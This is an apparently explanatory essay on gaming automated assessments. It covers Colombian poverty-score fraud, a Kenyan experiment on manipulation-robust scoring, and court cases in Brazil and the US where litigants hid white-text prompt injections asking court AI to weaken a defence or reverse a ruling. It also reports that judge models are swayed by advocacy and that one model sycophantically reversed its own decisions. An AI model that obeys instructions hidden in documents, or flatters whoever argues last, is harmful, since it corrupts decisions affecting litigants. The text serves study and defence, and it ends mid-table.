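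The central government wrote the questionnaire and the software that calculated the score. Municipalities carried out the interviews and entered the answers. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet.

### The break at 47 points

Living standards vary gradually from family to family, so about as many families should score 46 as 48. From 1994 to 1997 this was roughly true, and Camacho and Conover estimated the drop in the share of people just above a score of 47 at between 0.02 and 0.08. The drop grew to 0.87 in 1998, peaked at 1.68 in 2001 and was still 1.55 in 2003. These figures are apparently percentage points, since the graphs plot the percentage of people at each score. If people were spread evenly, only about 1% would have each score, so a drop of 1.5 points is very large.

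Such a break is good evidence of manipulation because innocent explanations would produce a different pattern. A recession that makes people poorer moves the whole curve to the left, but it doesn't create a sharp drop at the exact score on which health insurance depends. Colombia did have a recession in 1999, when its economy shrank by 4.2%, so Camacho and Conover applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody gained anything by looking poor. Those curves ran smoothly past 47. The formula's arithmetic didn't cause the break either, since its roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers also produce a smooth curve. And the municipalities had not moved on to poorer neighbourhoods over time.

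A break can't show which families had false scores, and it doesn't reveal all of the cheating. Lowering a family's score from 49 to 46 adds to the break, but lowering it from 70 to 31 has no visible effect at the threshold.

### Who changed the answers

Some families probably lied. Camacho and Conover mention stories of people who hid their possessions or borrowed children for the interview. But interviewers could see what the floor was made of, and families had to show identity cards or birth certificates.

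The clearest evidence points to officials. On a single day, one municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods, and all of them scored 31. Their records listed the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and named the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry person. Across the country, about 415,000 people belonged to families whose answers were suspiciously similar to another family's. Of these people, 91% were interviewed after 1997, and 97% fell below the threshold, compared with about half the people in the 1993 survey.

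The cheats mostly entered false answers and let the software calculate the scores. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the originals, and the recalculated scores had the same break at 47. An auditor who checked only the arithmetic would have found little wrong. A few officials were more careless. In four municipalities in one state, they recorded whole-number scores that the formula couldn't have produced.

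Cofone and Strandburg trust official records because the person assessed doesn't write them, but in Colombia the people who wrote them had their own reasons to cheat, and the main one seems to have been winning votes. At first many Colombians thought an interview was enough to qualify for benefits, and municipalities carried out bursts of interviews before mayoral elections, most noticeably in 1997. Once voters had learned that only a low score counted, and officials knew how to produce one, the bursts stopped and the break appeared. In the published version of their paper, Camacho and Conover (2011) describe the timing of the interviews as strategic and the break as corrupt.

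They also found larger breaks where elections were closer. When the winner's lead over the runner-up at the previous election was about 18 percentage points smaller, the break in the six months before the next election was 0.18 of a standard deviation larger. They found no such link in the six months before that, or in the same months of the previous year. One would expect this pattern if mayors were lowering scores to win votes. A mayor couldn't serve two terms in a row, but he could help his party or run for another office. The estimate comes from only 132 observations, so the connection with elections is less certain than the break itself.

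Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, or about a third of the number who should have qualified, at a cost of around 7% of the health and social security budget. They found scores lowered but not raised, so some of the three million may have been needy people whom the formula had missed, although a mayor who is buying votes has little reason to look for the neediest.

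### How much the formula contributed

The break appeared within months of the government's presentation, which makes disclosure a likely cause. But every municipality could learn the formula at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without access to it. The officials' motive also changed in those years, as voters realised they needed a low score.

The formula made cheating easier, but officials also needed a reason to cheat. They already had the scoring software before 1997 and could presumably have used trial and error to find answers that passed. Apparently few bothered while interviews alone were enough to please voters.

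The government introduced a new questionnaire and a secret formula in 2003, and it restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. Individuals still manipulated the new system, according to a 2008 study by Bottia and colleagues that Camacho and Conover cite.

### Why unequal costs spoil a ranking

People can change their answer to a single question if they think it matters. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study by Banerjee and colleagues in Indonesia, where researchers added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census and people then under-reported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey. The government could correct its totals fairly easily if every owner had the same chance of hiding a television, but it would have more trouble deciding which families were poor if some owners hid theirs and others didn't.

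The latest version of that paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), includes a simple model of this problem. Suppose a scoring rule puts a weight of b on some feature, so that each extra unit is worth b to the person assessed. Changing the feature by x units costs her

(c/2) × x²

where c is higher for people who find the change harder. The first unit is cheap and each further one costs more. Her net gain is bx − (c/2)x², and she does best by stopping when one more unit would cost as much as it earns. That happens when cx = b, so she changes the feature by

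x = b/c

Two hypothetical applicants, Ana and Ben, have true values of 5 and 6. The scoring rule has a weight of 2, and the difficulty of raising the reported value is 1 for Ana and 4 for Ben. Ana raises hers by 2/1 = 2 and reports 7, while Ben raises his by 2/4 = 0.5 and reports 6.5. Ana therefore ranks above Ben, although Ben is the better applicant.

If both had a cost of 1, they would report 7 and 8, and their order would stay the same, as it does when every prisoner understates his temper by the same amount. The ranking is corrupted because gaming is harder for some people than for others. Björkegren and colleagues credit the economists Frankel and Kartik with showing in theory how such differences "muddle" what a person's behaviour reveals.

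Differences in gaming ability can even help the assessor if the better applicants find gaming easier. If Ana and Ben swapped gaming abilities, they would report 5.5 and 8, and Ben's lead would grow from 1 to 2.5. An assessor can't rely on this, because gaming ability is often unrelated to the quality being assessed.

### Discounting a feature instead of dropping it

An assessor can reduce the problem by giving the feature less weight. If the weight in the example falls from 2 to 1, Ana reports 6 and Ben reports 6.25, so they are back in the right order. Dropping the feature would stop the gaming, but if it were the only feature, the assessor could not tell Ana and Ben apart. With several features, she can move weight towards those that are hard for everyone to change.

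According to *Strategic Feature Selection*, policymakers often drop features that are easy to manipulate, but it isn't well understood when this improves predictions. In simulations based on their Kenyan data, Björkegren and colleagues found that giving such features less weight predicted better than dropping them. Some of the phone habits that best predicted a person's income or intelligence were easy to alter, so a rule without them lost useful information.

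The usual approach in industry is to keep the rule secret and retrain it periodically on new data, but this can fail badly. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case where manipulation could do a lot of damage. An ordinary rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on honest data and 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining on the gamed data produced a rule that almost ignored the most heavily gamed feature, and the error fell to 1,491. People then had no reason to game that feature, so it looked reliable again. The next retraining restored its weight, and the error rose to 4,215. The rule was still swinging back and forth after a thousand rounds. A rule that accounted for gaming from the start had an error of 6.9.

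### The phone experiment in Kenya

Many Kenyans borrow small sums from apps that decide whom to lend to by analysing how applicants use their phones. According to a 2018 estimate, 27% of adults had such a loan outstanding. Borrowers have an incentive to work out what the apps reward. Björkegren and colleagues quote a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who studied one lender's decisions for months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

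The researchers recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, including calls, texts and battery levels. Because financial regulations prevented them from making loans, they instead paid people according to what the app predicted about them, such as whether they had a high income or did well on a puzzle-based intelligence test. A participant could earn up to 1,000 shillings a week, or about $10, by using the phone the way a high earner would.

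The researchers first had to find out how hard each habit was to change. In some weeks a participant got a flat payment whatever she did, and in others she got a randomly chosen payment for one habit, such as 3 shillings for every text she sent in the evening. Sending texts was the easiest habit to change. With the estimated values of c, the b/c formula gives about 29 extra texts a week for a payment of one cent per text, but only two extra calls for one cent per call made. Calls received were harder to increase because they depend on other people, and the average length of a call barely changed.

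Participants also differed in how easily they could change their habits. It was twice as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for someone at the 10th. People who described their technical skills as advanced had an advantage of only 9%, so the researchers couldn't have predicted most of this difference from what people said about themselves.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) check the assumption about costs in their online appendix. If the assumption is right, doubling the payment should double the change in behaviour. The data roughly fit this, though people seemed to respond less to deductions than to rewards.

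### Comparing the two rules

Björkegren and colleagues then built two rules for each trait. The ordinary rule used the weights that best fitted people's normal behaviour, while the adjusted rule used the weights that should fit best after people had changed their behaviour in response. Each rule used at most three features, so participants could follow it on a small screen.

The ordinary rule for income paid 0.63 shillings for each call made and 0.07 for each text received, and deducted 0.40 for each text sent. The adjusted rule paid 0.54 for each call made and deducted only 0.11 for each text sent. It paid nothing for texts received and deducted 0.12 for each text sent or received in the evening. Evening texting is somewhat harder to change.

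In the last weeks of the study, the researchers randomly chose who would see the formula. One group learned only the trait and the maximum reward. The other group also got the formula in plain words (for example, ten calls would earn 5 shillings) and a calculator with sliders for trying out different amounts.

People who had not seen the formula were bad at guessing what it rewarded. Only 38.5% of the measured changes in their behaviour went in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4% among people who had seen it. Many of the individual changes were too small to distinguish from chance, but the overall difference suggests that secrecy hindered gaming here.

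The researchers measured each rule's error as the typical gap between what it paid people and what they should have received given their real traits:

| Rule | Typical error, formula secret | Typical error, formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure increased the ordinary rule's error by 23% and the adjusted rule's error by 11%. Björkegren and colleagues report 9.3% for the adjusted rule because they compare its error when disclosed with the ordinary rule's error when secret. That is the right comparison for a lender considering switching to the adjusted rule and publishing it at the same time.

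Once both rules were public, the adjusted rule's error across all traits combined was 11% smaller than the ordinary rule's, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the error was 5% smaller, which could easily be chance (p = 0.495).

The exact percentages are uncertain. Phone use accounted for only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence scores, so even the secret rules predicted those traits poorly. The researchers chose the traits partly because the two rules differed on them, and they acknowledge in the appendix that this favours traits that are sensitive to manipulation, which probably makes the adjusted rule look better than it is. They also had to exclude a week of data after a server failure. The estimates changed between versions too. The 2020 paper put the losses from disclosure at 23% and about 8%, while *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate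 Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) put them at 17% and 6%. The adjusted rule did better in all three versions, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

### Applying the results to courts

Colombia's government gave its formula to the people who kept the records, not to the families. The closest parallel in a court would be telling clerks or court-appointed experts how an AI judge weighs what they write. The study is therefore a warning about insiders, but it provides little evidence about how litigants would behave. Litigants also usually have an opponent with a reason to contest false information, while a Colombian family with a falsely low score did not.

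A court would find it hard to detect manipulation by looking for a break like the one at 47. That method needs thousands of cases scored on the same scale, with a known cut-off. An AI judge that only finds for one party doesn't produce such scores.

The Kenyan participants could win at most $10, and each challenge lasted a week, which left no time for a coaching business to develop. Litigants often have far more at stake, and their lawyers may argue similar cases for years, so they would probably exploit a published formula more thoroughly. However, the participants had permission to game the rule, whereas a court can punish a party who submits false evidence.

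It is also unclear what the equivalent disclosure would be for an AI judge built on an LLM, which has no short list of scoring weights to publish. A court could publish the instructions it gives the model, but neither study tested that kind of disclosure.

Adjusting an AI judge for unequal costs would also be difficult. Costs surely differ between litigants, if only because some can afford much better advocates. But Björkegren and colleagues needed weeks of randomised payments to measure the cost of changing simple phone habits. When they asked 171 people to guess those costs instead, the guesses correlated with the measured values at only 0.30. For a legal brief, somebody would first have to decide which features to measure.

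As Björkegren and colleagues noted in 2020, the Kenyan model also leaves out the possibility that people who learn the formula will make real improvements. A court would welcome these. For example, if a builder learns that the judge gives weight to dated invoices and submits hers, the court has better evidence. Neither study measured how disclosure benefits the people assessed, such as how many Colombian families would have found mistakes in their own scores if they had also been given the formula.

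## Hidden instructions to AI in court filings

Some litigants have tried to influence a court's AI without knowing how it weighs a case. They put instructions for the AI in their filings, in text that human readers can't see. In 2026, courts in Brazil and the United States began to punish people for this technique, which is called prompt injection.

Website owners who hid popular search words on their pages were changing what the search engine measured, whereas someone who hides an instruction is trying to change how the assessor measures.

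### Why an LLM may obey a document it was asked to read

Suppose a judge asks an LLM to summarise a petition. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* explains that most AI systems first convert the file to plain text, extracting the letters and largely ignoring their colour, size and position. White text on a white page therefore reaches the model in the same form as black text. A system that worked from an image of the page would miss the white text, but Sagin, who chairs the AI commission of the bar in the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso, says few systems work that way.

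The software then joins the petition to the judge's request, and the model receives both as one sequence of words and word fragments. It writes its answer by repeatedly predicting what should come next, given everything in the sequence. A conventional program can keep commands and data apart. Searching a well-built library catalogue for a book called "Delete All Records" deletes nothing, because the program treats the title only as something to look up. But an LLM receives both the request and the petition as ordinary language, and has to infer from context which sentences to act on.

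Developers can mark where the petition begins and ends, and train the model to put the user's request first. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions hidden in the petition, but because the behavior is learned from training, it can fail on a document unlike those the model was trained on. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ, 2026) considers the risk inherent in models that process material from other people, such as petitions and attachments.

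Making the text invisible doesn't make a model any more likely to obey it. It only keeps people from noticing.

### The Parauapebas petition

The first Brazilian sanction came in an employment case in Parauapebas, in the northern state of Pará. A man claimed R$842,500.87 for three years of unregistered work. Lerer recounts in *When Text Became a Weapon* that the defendant never filed a response or came to the hearing. The man's two lawyers had put a line of white text in the petition that asked any AI reading it to write a weak response to the claim. The defendant's side writes the response, so the most likely target was an AI used by the defendant's lawyer. But the judge treated the line as an attack on the court as well.

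The court was using Galileu, a tool that helps judges and staff in Brazil's labour courts draft rulings, according to Marques in *Prompt injection*. It is close to an AI judge, though a human must review its output. The regional labour court that built Galileu described what happened in a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026). Galileu found the hidden passage, warned the user and excluded the passage from further processing. The judge, Luiz Carlos de Araújo Santos Junior, then examined the text himself before taking any action.

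Other accounts give people more of the credit. Lerer writes that a clerk exposed the words by changing the font colour, and Sagin writes that the court noticed something odd about the document's form. The accounts could all be true if the tool flagged the document and a person then uncovered the text.

On 12 May 2026 the judge fined the two lawyers 10% of the sum claimed, about R$84,250, and reported them to the bar and to the labour court's disciplinary office. Brazil's code of civil procedure requires everyone in a case to act in good faith and allows a fine of up to 20% of the claim for an affront to the dignity of the courts.

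The code normally exempts lawyers from this fine and leaves their discipline to the bar. In passages Sagin quotes, the judge reasoned that the exemption exists to protect lawyers' independence when they represent clients, and that a lawyer who sabotages the court isn't representing anybody. The judge didn't blame the client, who didn't help draft the petition and later won part of his claim.

He also held that the offence was complete once the lawyers had filed the document, whether or not any AI had read it. The case required a rule like this because the defendant had filed no response for an AI to weaken. But the judge took the lack of harm into account when he set the fine at half the maximum.

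*A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026) reports the lawyers' public statement that they disagreed with the fine and had meant to protect their client from AI. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a line in which they asked for a poor response from the other side.

The OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) records that Galileu detected another attempt in Bahia, where the regional labour court fined a lawyer from Salvador. Bahia's state court, which is separate, has since caught an attempt in a habeas corpus case, according to Bahia Notícias' *TJ-BA flagra tentativa de fraude envolvendo IA em julgamento de Habeas Corpus*. In Paraíba, an appeal judge refused to suspend fines totalling R$32,800, according to PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026). The Rondônia bar provisionally suspended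 a lawyer under investigation for prompt injection without waiting for the court's formal notice, according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026).

### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

In the American case, Matthew Elliott, representing himself, sued the New York Bariatric Group in a Connecticut state court in October 2025, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. After a clerk denied one of his motions, he filed papers with tiny white text asking any AI that read them to agree with him and reverse the denial. The court was not using AI. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* places the filing in late July 2026, and Gizmodo's *Dude Reportedly Hides Prompt Injections in Legal Filing* dates it to 26 July. The court issued its decision on 6 August.

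Judge Walter Spader found the hidden text without software when he noticed unusual white space in the printed papers, according to Bush and Gray (2026) in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*. He ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him not to conceal text. Elliott then hid more text, this time jokes and a link to a cartoon clip, some of it on the morning of the hearing.

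Elliott said he had been auditing the court. Some of its orders consisted of the single word "DENIED", and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading his pleadings. He told 404 Media that either no AI read the instruction and it had no effect, or an AI did and the audit succeeded. A third possibility is that an AI obeyed the instruction without anyone noticing. He could also have tested whether a machine was reading his papers without asking it to side with him.

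His suspicion had some basis. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, by the law firm Holland & Hart, points out that American courts vary in how they use AI on briefs and don't always make it public. But Spader didn't believe the explanation. He wrote that the court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the text hadn't affected any ruling, but that the attempt was still wrong.

Connecticut's recently adopted court rule on AI didn't cover what Elliott had done. It requires people to check what an AI tool produces, but Elliott had tampered with what somebody else's tool would read. According to Berman's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, which quotes the decision at length, Spader relied instead on the duty of candour, which forbids misleading the court, and on the court's inherent power to protect its proceedings. Bush and Gray add that Spader found the conduct incompatible with the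 good-faith certification that Connecticut requires for filings.

Spader argued that a hidden instruction breaches a duty of candour even when it contains no false statement, because a filing rests on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". Someone who adds a second message for machines deceives the reader about the document itself.

He compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, in which one side contacts the judge without the other's knowledge. Opponents can't answer an argument they don't know about. The comparison isn't exact, because Elliott's opponents could have found the text by copying the filing into a plain text editor, a check that the law firm Alston & Bird recommends. Hidden text is also worse than a private letter to a judge in one respect, because Elliott's message, as Spader observed, was secret from the court too.

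Spader required Elliott to file on paper instead of electronically, calling this the narrowest measure that would reliably deal with the problem. He imposed no fine and let the lawsuit continue. Elliott objected that light-grey text could still get through when clerks scan paper filings. The objection is fair for grey text, but white text disappears when a filing is printed.

Santos Junior could impose a fine already in the code, though he had to explain why it applied to lawyers. Spader could rely only on general duties, and he cited a Brazilian ruling in support, which he had translated with Google's Gemini. Both judges punished the attempt without asking whether it had worked. Bush and Gray describe Spader's ruling as apparently the first of its kind in the United States, but as an unpublished trial-court decision it doesn't bind other courts.

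### What the detected cases can't show

In November 2026, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, one of the country's highest courts, reported hidden commands in at least 40 filings (Bonin, 2026, *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*). We can infer little about how common the practice is without knowing how many filings the court checked. Forty filings would be one in 100 if it checked 4,000, but one in 10,000 if it checked 400,000. Fewer than 40 people may have cheated, since one law firm could have copied the same template into many filings.

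Detection has also depended on who happened to look. A São Paulo firm filed a petition with a hidden instruction in 2025, but the instruction was discovered only in May 2026, when the court was using its own AI tools on the file. The firm told Tavares it was still trying to find out where the text had come from, because many people worked on its documents. In Minas Gerais, lawyers for the opposing party, a bank, found a command hidden on 20 pages of an appeal. The judge fined the lawyer responsible R$8,100.

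The run of cases since May could mean that more lawyers are trying the trick, or only that more courts are searching for it. The cases probably also overrepresent clumsy attempts. White text is the simplest method, and Lerer points out that nobody knows whether people are using ones that are harder to detect.

Researchers could in principle get a much better estimate by searching a random sample of recent filings for passages addressed to an AI. They could draw the sample from the National Council of Justice's plain-text archive of court documents, which held about 3.6 billion documents in 2023, according to Sagin. The search would still miss any instructions removed in the conversion to plain text.

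It is even harder to find out whether a hidden instruction has ever worked. If one did, the decision probably looked ordinary and nobody questioned it. Finding the text later wouldn't show whether it had affected the decision. The instruction in São Paulo asked for several routine early orders in the claimant's favour, which a court might have granted anyway. To find out, someone would have to run the court's system on the filing many times both with and without the hidden text, because an LLM's answers vary.

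404 Media gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, and ChatGPT ruled against him. When asked about hidden instructions, it replied that it had noticed and ignored one, and that the text raised a concern about the filer's credibility. The trick might even backfire, but this was one run of one system, with no clean copy for comparison, and a model's account of what influenced it isn't reliable evidence. In the Estonian exam test, by contrast, an added instruction raised the mark of every essay.

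### Text that everyone can see

Brazil's Supreme Court dealt with its first case in September 2026. *Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF* (Agência Brasil, 2026) reports that a tool built by the court's technology staff to look for malicious interference flagged a lawyer's filing. The lawyer had hidden more than 400 words of argument for his side, along with the outcome he wanted, and had included the passage twice. He admitted it and said he had acted out of distress because the lower courts hadn't considered his point. Justices Cristiano Zanin and Alexandre de Moraes voted to fine him R$3,242, according to *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* (Macia, 2026). Zanin said he doesn't use AI for his votes. Days later, Moraes fined a lawyer R$5,000 in a separate case, according to *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (Maia, 2026).

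A brief is supposed to argue for a client and suggest an outcome, so the same 400 words would probably have been unremarkable if the lawyer had printed them in black. Spader also treated concealment as the problem. He wrote that Elliott had been free to address the court's possible use of AI in plain words that everybody could see and answer. By that reasoning, even a direct request to an AI might be acceptable if it were visible, although a Brazilian judge who regards the tactic as sabotage might disagree.

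The Parauapebas and Connecticut rulings therefore don't cover a lawyer who tunes visible writing to get a better assessment from a model. She might test twenty versions of a brief on a chatbot, varying the headings, the phrasing and the order of the arguments, and file the one it rates highest. She has hidden nothing in the document, so her opponent can read and answer every word, and if what she writes is true, she hasn't misled the court. Lerer worries that such tuning could still favour litigants with better tools and more technical knowledge, even when nobody acts in bad faith.

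## How far AI judges can be swayed by advocacy

Tuning the visible text of a brief for an AI judge helps only if the judge's decision depends on how well the brief is written. Some dependence is healthy, because a fair hearing requires a judge whom arguments can persuade. But if the better advocate usually wins whatever the merits, the judge is evaluating the lawyers' skill instead of the case.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, measured how much a judge's decision depends on which advocate argued a side, with the case held fixed. They call this persuadability.

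### The Suttle and Lillis experiment

The study used 15 real appeals on which the judges had disagreed, so none had an agreed right answer. Five came from the US federal courts of appeals, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court. OpenAI's o1 model summarised the facts and the legal issue in each case.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as advocates. Suttle and Lillis picked these models because preliminary tests suggested that they differed in skill. Each model wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, half from the facts alone and half after seeing a summary of the arguments in the real appeal. Together they wrote 1,200 arguments. In each trial, a judge model read the facts, the issue and one argument for each side, then named a winner. The two arguments always came from different advocates.

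The large judge models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Qwen3-32B. The small ones were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-8B and two Mistral models. Nearly all ran with more reasoning and with less, for a total of 20 set-ups and 24,000 trials.

The advocates were randomly assigned to sides, which separates the effect of the advocate from the effect of the case. Suppose a judge model favors the tenant in a housing dispute. GPT-5.1 will argue for the tenant in about half its trials and for the landlord in the rest, so the judge's preference will help it about as often as it hurts. If GPT-5.1 still wins well over half its trials, the reason must be something in what it wrote.

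For any two advocates, Suttle and Lillis define a judge's pairwise persuadability as

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials each advocate won against the other, and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, p₂ is (75 − 25)/200 = 0.25. The measure runs from 0, when the two do equally well, to 0.5, when one of them always wins. Population persuadability applies the same idea to all six pairs of advocates at once: it adds up the gaps |m₁ − m₂| and divides by twice the total number of trials. Adding 0.5 to either figure gives the stronger advocate's win rate.

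Advocacy swayed all 20 set-ups to some degree. Suttle and Lillis report that the stronger advocate in a pair typically won 58% to 71% of the time, though the highest value in their table works out at 70%. In the most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won 63% to just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

The typical figures probably overstate the effect a little. The formula counts a gap between two advocates whichever is ahead, so chance alone produces a positive score. With about 100 trials per pair, as here, a judge unaffected by the arguments would score about 0.04 on average, while the lowest actual score was 0.08.

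### Why a low score isn't always good

A judge model can score low because it forms its own view of the case and sticks to it, or because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. Suttle and Lillis ran two follow-up tests to find out which. In one, they swapped the order of the parties and their arguments in the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. In the other, each judge decided the case without any arguments, then received a single argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result.

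| Judge model | Stronger advocate's typical win rate | Win rate in most lopsided pairing | Result changed when order was swapped | Result changed after one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (chat) | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 82% | 26% | 93% |
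| GPT-5-nano | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

(The win rates are for arguments written from the facts alone. All rows use the higher reasoning setting, except DeepSeek's chat version and GPT-5-nano, which reasoned little or not at all. Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro before the follow-ups, so Gemini 3.1 Pro stood in for it.)

GPT-5-nano apparently chose between competing arguments almost at random, which gave it low scores in the first two columns and made it look like the most independent judge. Its decision changed more than half the time when the arguments were reordered, and it gave way to a one-sided argument 82% of the time. The big commercial models had similarly low scores for a better reason, since they mostly kept their own view when they heard only the other side.

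Suttle and Lillis conclude that the order of the arguments matters for every judge, but some of these changes are just the models' ordinary inconsistency. When Gemini 3.1 Pro decided cases without arguments, it gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs on the same case would disagree up to about 15% of the time. Its 11% change rate may therefore have nothing to do with order. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, two runs would disagree about 6% of the time, well below the 18% in the table.

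The one-sided test resembles an undefended lawsuit, like the Brazilian employment claim in which the defendant never responded. Another version of the test is relevant to any procedure in which a party can object to a draft decision. In this version, the prompt included the model's own earlier decision, followed by the argument against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision 55% of the time instead of 11%, while GPT-5.1's rate fell slightly, from 17% to 11%. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's increase to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whoever is talking to the model, which training it to be helpful can instil.

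### Good arguments or good style

If the stronger advocates won by raising better legal points, the judges were working as intended. Suttle and Lillis tested for this in several ways. They gave advocates a summary of the real arguments, which should have helped the weaker ones catch up. Persuadability was lower with the summary in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but never by a statistically significant amount. They also had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself that hadn't seen the summary. The copy with the summary won more often with all four judges tested, but usually by a small margin.

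So legal content plays some part, but giving the weaker advocate the points that real lawyers had made still left a large gap. With the summaries provided, the strongest advocate still beat the weakest between 66% and 90% of the time. The remaining gap may come from style, or from skill in developing a point, which is also part of good advocacy.

Two law graduates then read 180 pairs of arguments and chose the argument in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the models did. Neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the models consistently did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, when chance would have given about 90, so their choices are a poor standard for judging the models. The disagreement with the models over GPT-4o is therefore only weak evidence that the models respond to something lawyers don't value.

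Some preferences differed between judges in ways an advocate could use. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B sided 59% of the time with the party that made more separate arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only about 44% of the time. A lawyer who knew which model would read her brief might therefore add arguments for Qwen3-8B or cut them for Gemini 3 Pro. But the experiment didn't vary the number of arguments alone, so some other difference between the advocates may explain these results.

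The study's biggest gap is that it has no human comparison. Nobody knows whether 60% or 70% is high for a human judge because, as Suttle says, finding out would require experiments on judges. The study also used only 15 cases, all of them close ones, where argument ought to matter most. The AI judges read a short summary instead of a full record, and none of the evidence was disputed.

The results also come from models that their makers have since surpassed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest in the study, appears only in the follow-ups. Among the large commercial models, more reasoning was associated with slightly lower persuadability in five of six comparisons, which suggests newer models may be harder to sway. But advocates will use newer models too, and the score depends on both the judge and the gap between the advocates.

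### Sympathy and precedent

Advocates also try to make their clients look deserving, and this can work on human judges. Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges an appeal against a war crimes conviction. Each judge received a precedent that supported either upholding or overturning the conviction. The defendant had either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or publicly ridiculed the tribunal. The judges were easier on the remorseful defendant, and the precedent had no significant effect on their decisions.

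Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o 100 times. It tended to follow the precedent, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. GPT-4o differed most from the human judges when the precedent supported convicting the remorseful defendant. It upheld his conviction in all 25 runs, but only about 40% of the judges did.

Sympathy did sway Llama 4 Scout and, at one of two randomness settings, GPT-4.1, but not Gemini 3 Pro. The court's instructions also matter. GPT-4o became sensitive to the defendant's character when Posner and Saran told it to assess the trial judgment as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge. They suggest that it missed the sympathetic details as a judge because it received only summaries of the longest documents. That seems unlikely, since by their own account those details were in the agreed facts and the briefs,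 which it received in full.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used an ordinary car accident because a war crimes appeal is an unusual case. A passenger had suffered $750,000 in pain and similar losses, and the judge had to choose between Kansas law, which caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which doesn't cap them. Wyoming courts must apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while South Dakota courts must apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which the experiment took to be the state where both people lived.

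GPT-5 chose the correct law in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. In an earlier experiment by Klerman and Spamann, 61 federal judges chose correctly 52% of the time. Sympathy for either party had no significant effect on GPT-5 or on the judges. The judges seem to have disliked the cap itself, since they applied it in 31% of their decisions when the law called for it in 46%. Some of the decisions counted as errors may have been legitimate, because South Dakota's test allows discretion.

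A judge like GPT-5 would be hard to sway with a tearful statement or a rehearsed show of remorse, except where the law makes remorse relevant. It would also be hard to talk out of a clear rule. In every run of the car accident experiment, one side's brief argued for the wrong state's law, and GPT-5 never accepted it. This is consistent with the results of Suttle and Lillis, whose cases had no clear answer. Advocacy probably matters much less when the law settles the question, although the car accident experiment didn't vary the quality of the briefs.

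Strict rule-following could also help some people who game the rules. If a company arranges a deal so that it just satisfies the wording of a rule, a human judge may refuse to reward the manoeuvre, but a judge that always applies the rule as written would allow it. Posner and Saran regard the human willingness to depart from rules as a possible strength. They point out that law students had decided the war crimes case much as GPT-4o did, and that few people would want students to replace judges.

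### False statements of the law

Following the law closely helps a judge only if it has the right law. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to errors in the legal documents they read. They used an LLM to create 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of EU legislation affects another, for instance by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered from memory, then with the real legislation, and then with doctored versions containing wrong dates, exceptions or links between laws. The doctored text never stated a wrong answer outright, and the instructions let the models disregard material that seemed misleading.

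| Model | Correct from memory | Correct with real documents | Correct with doctored documents |
|---|---|---|---|
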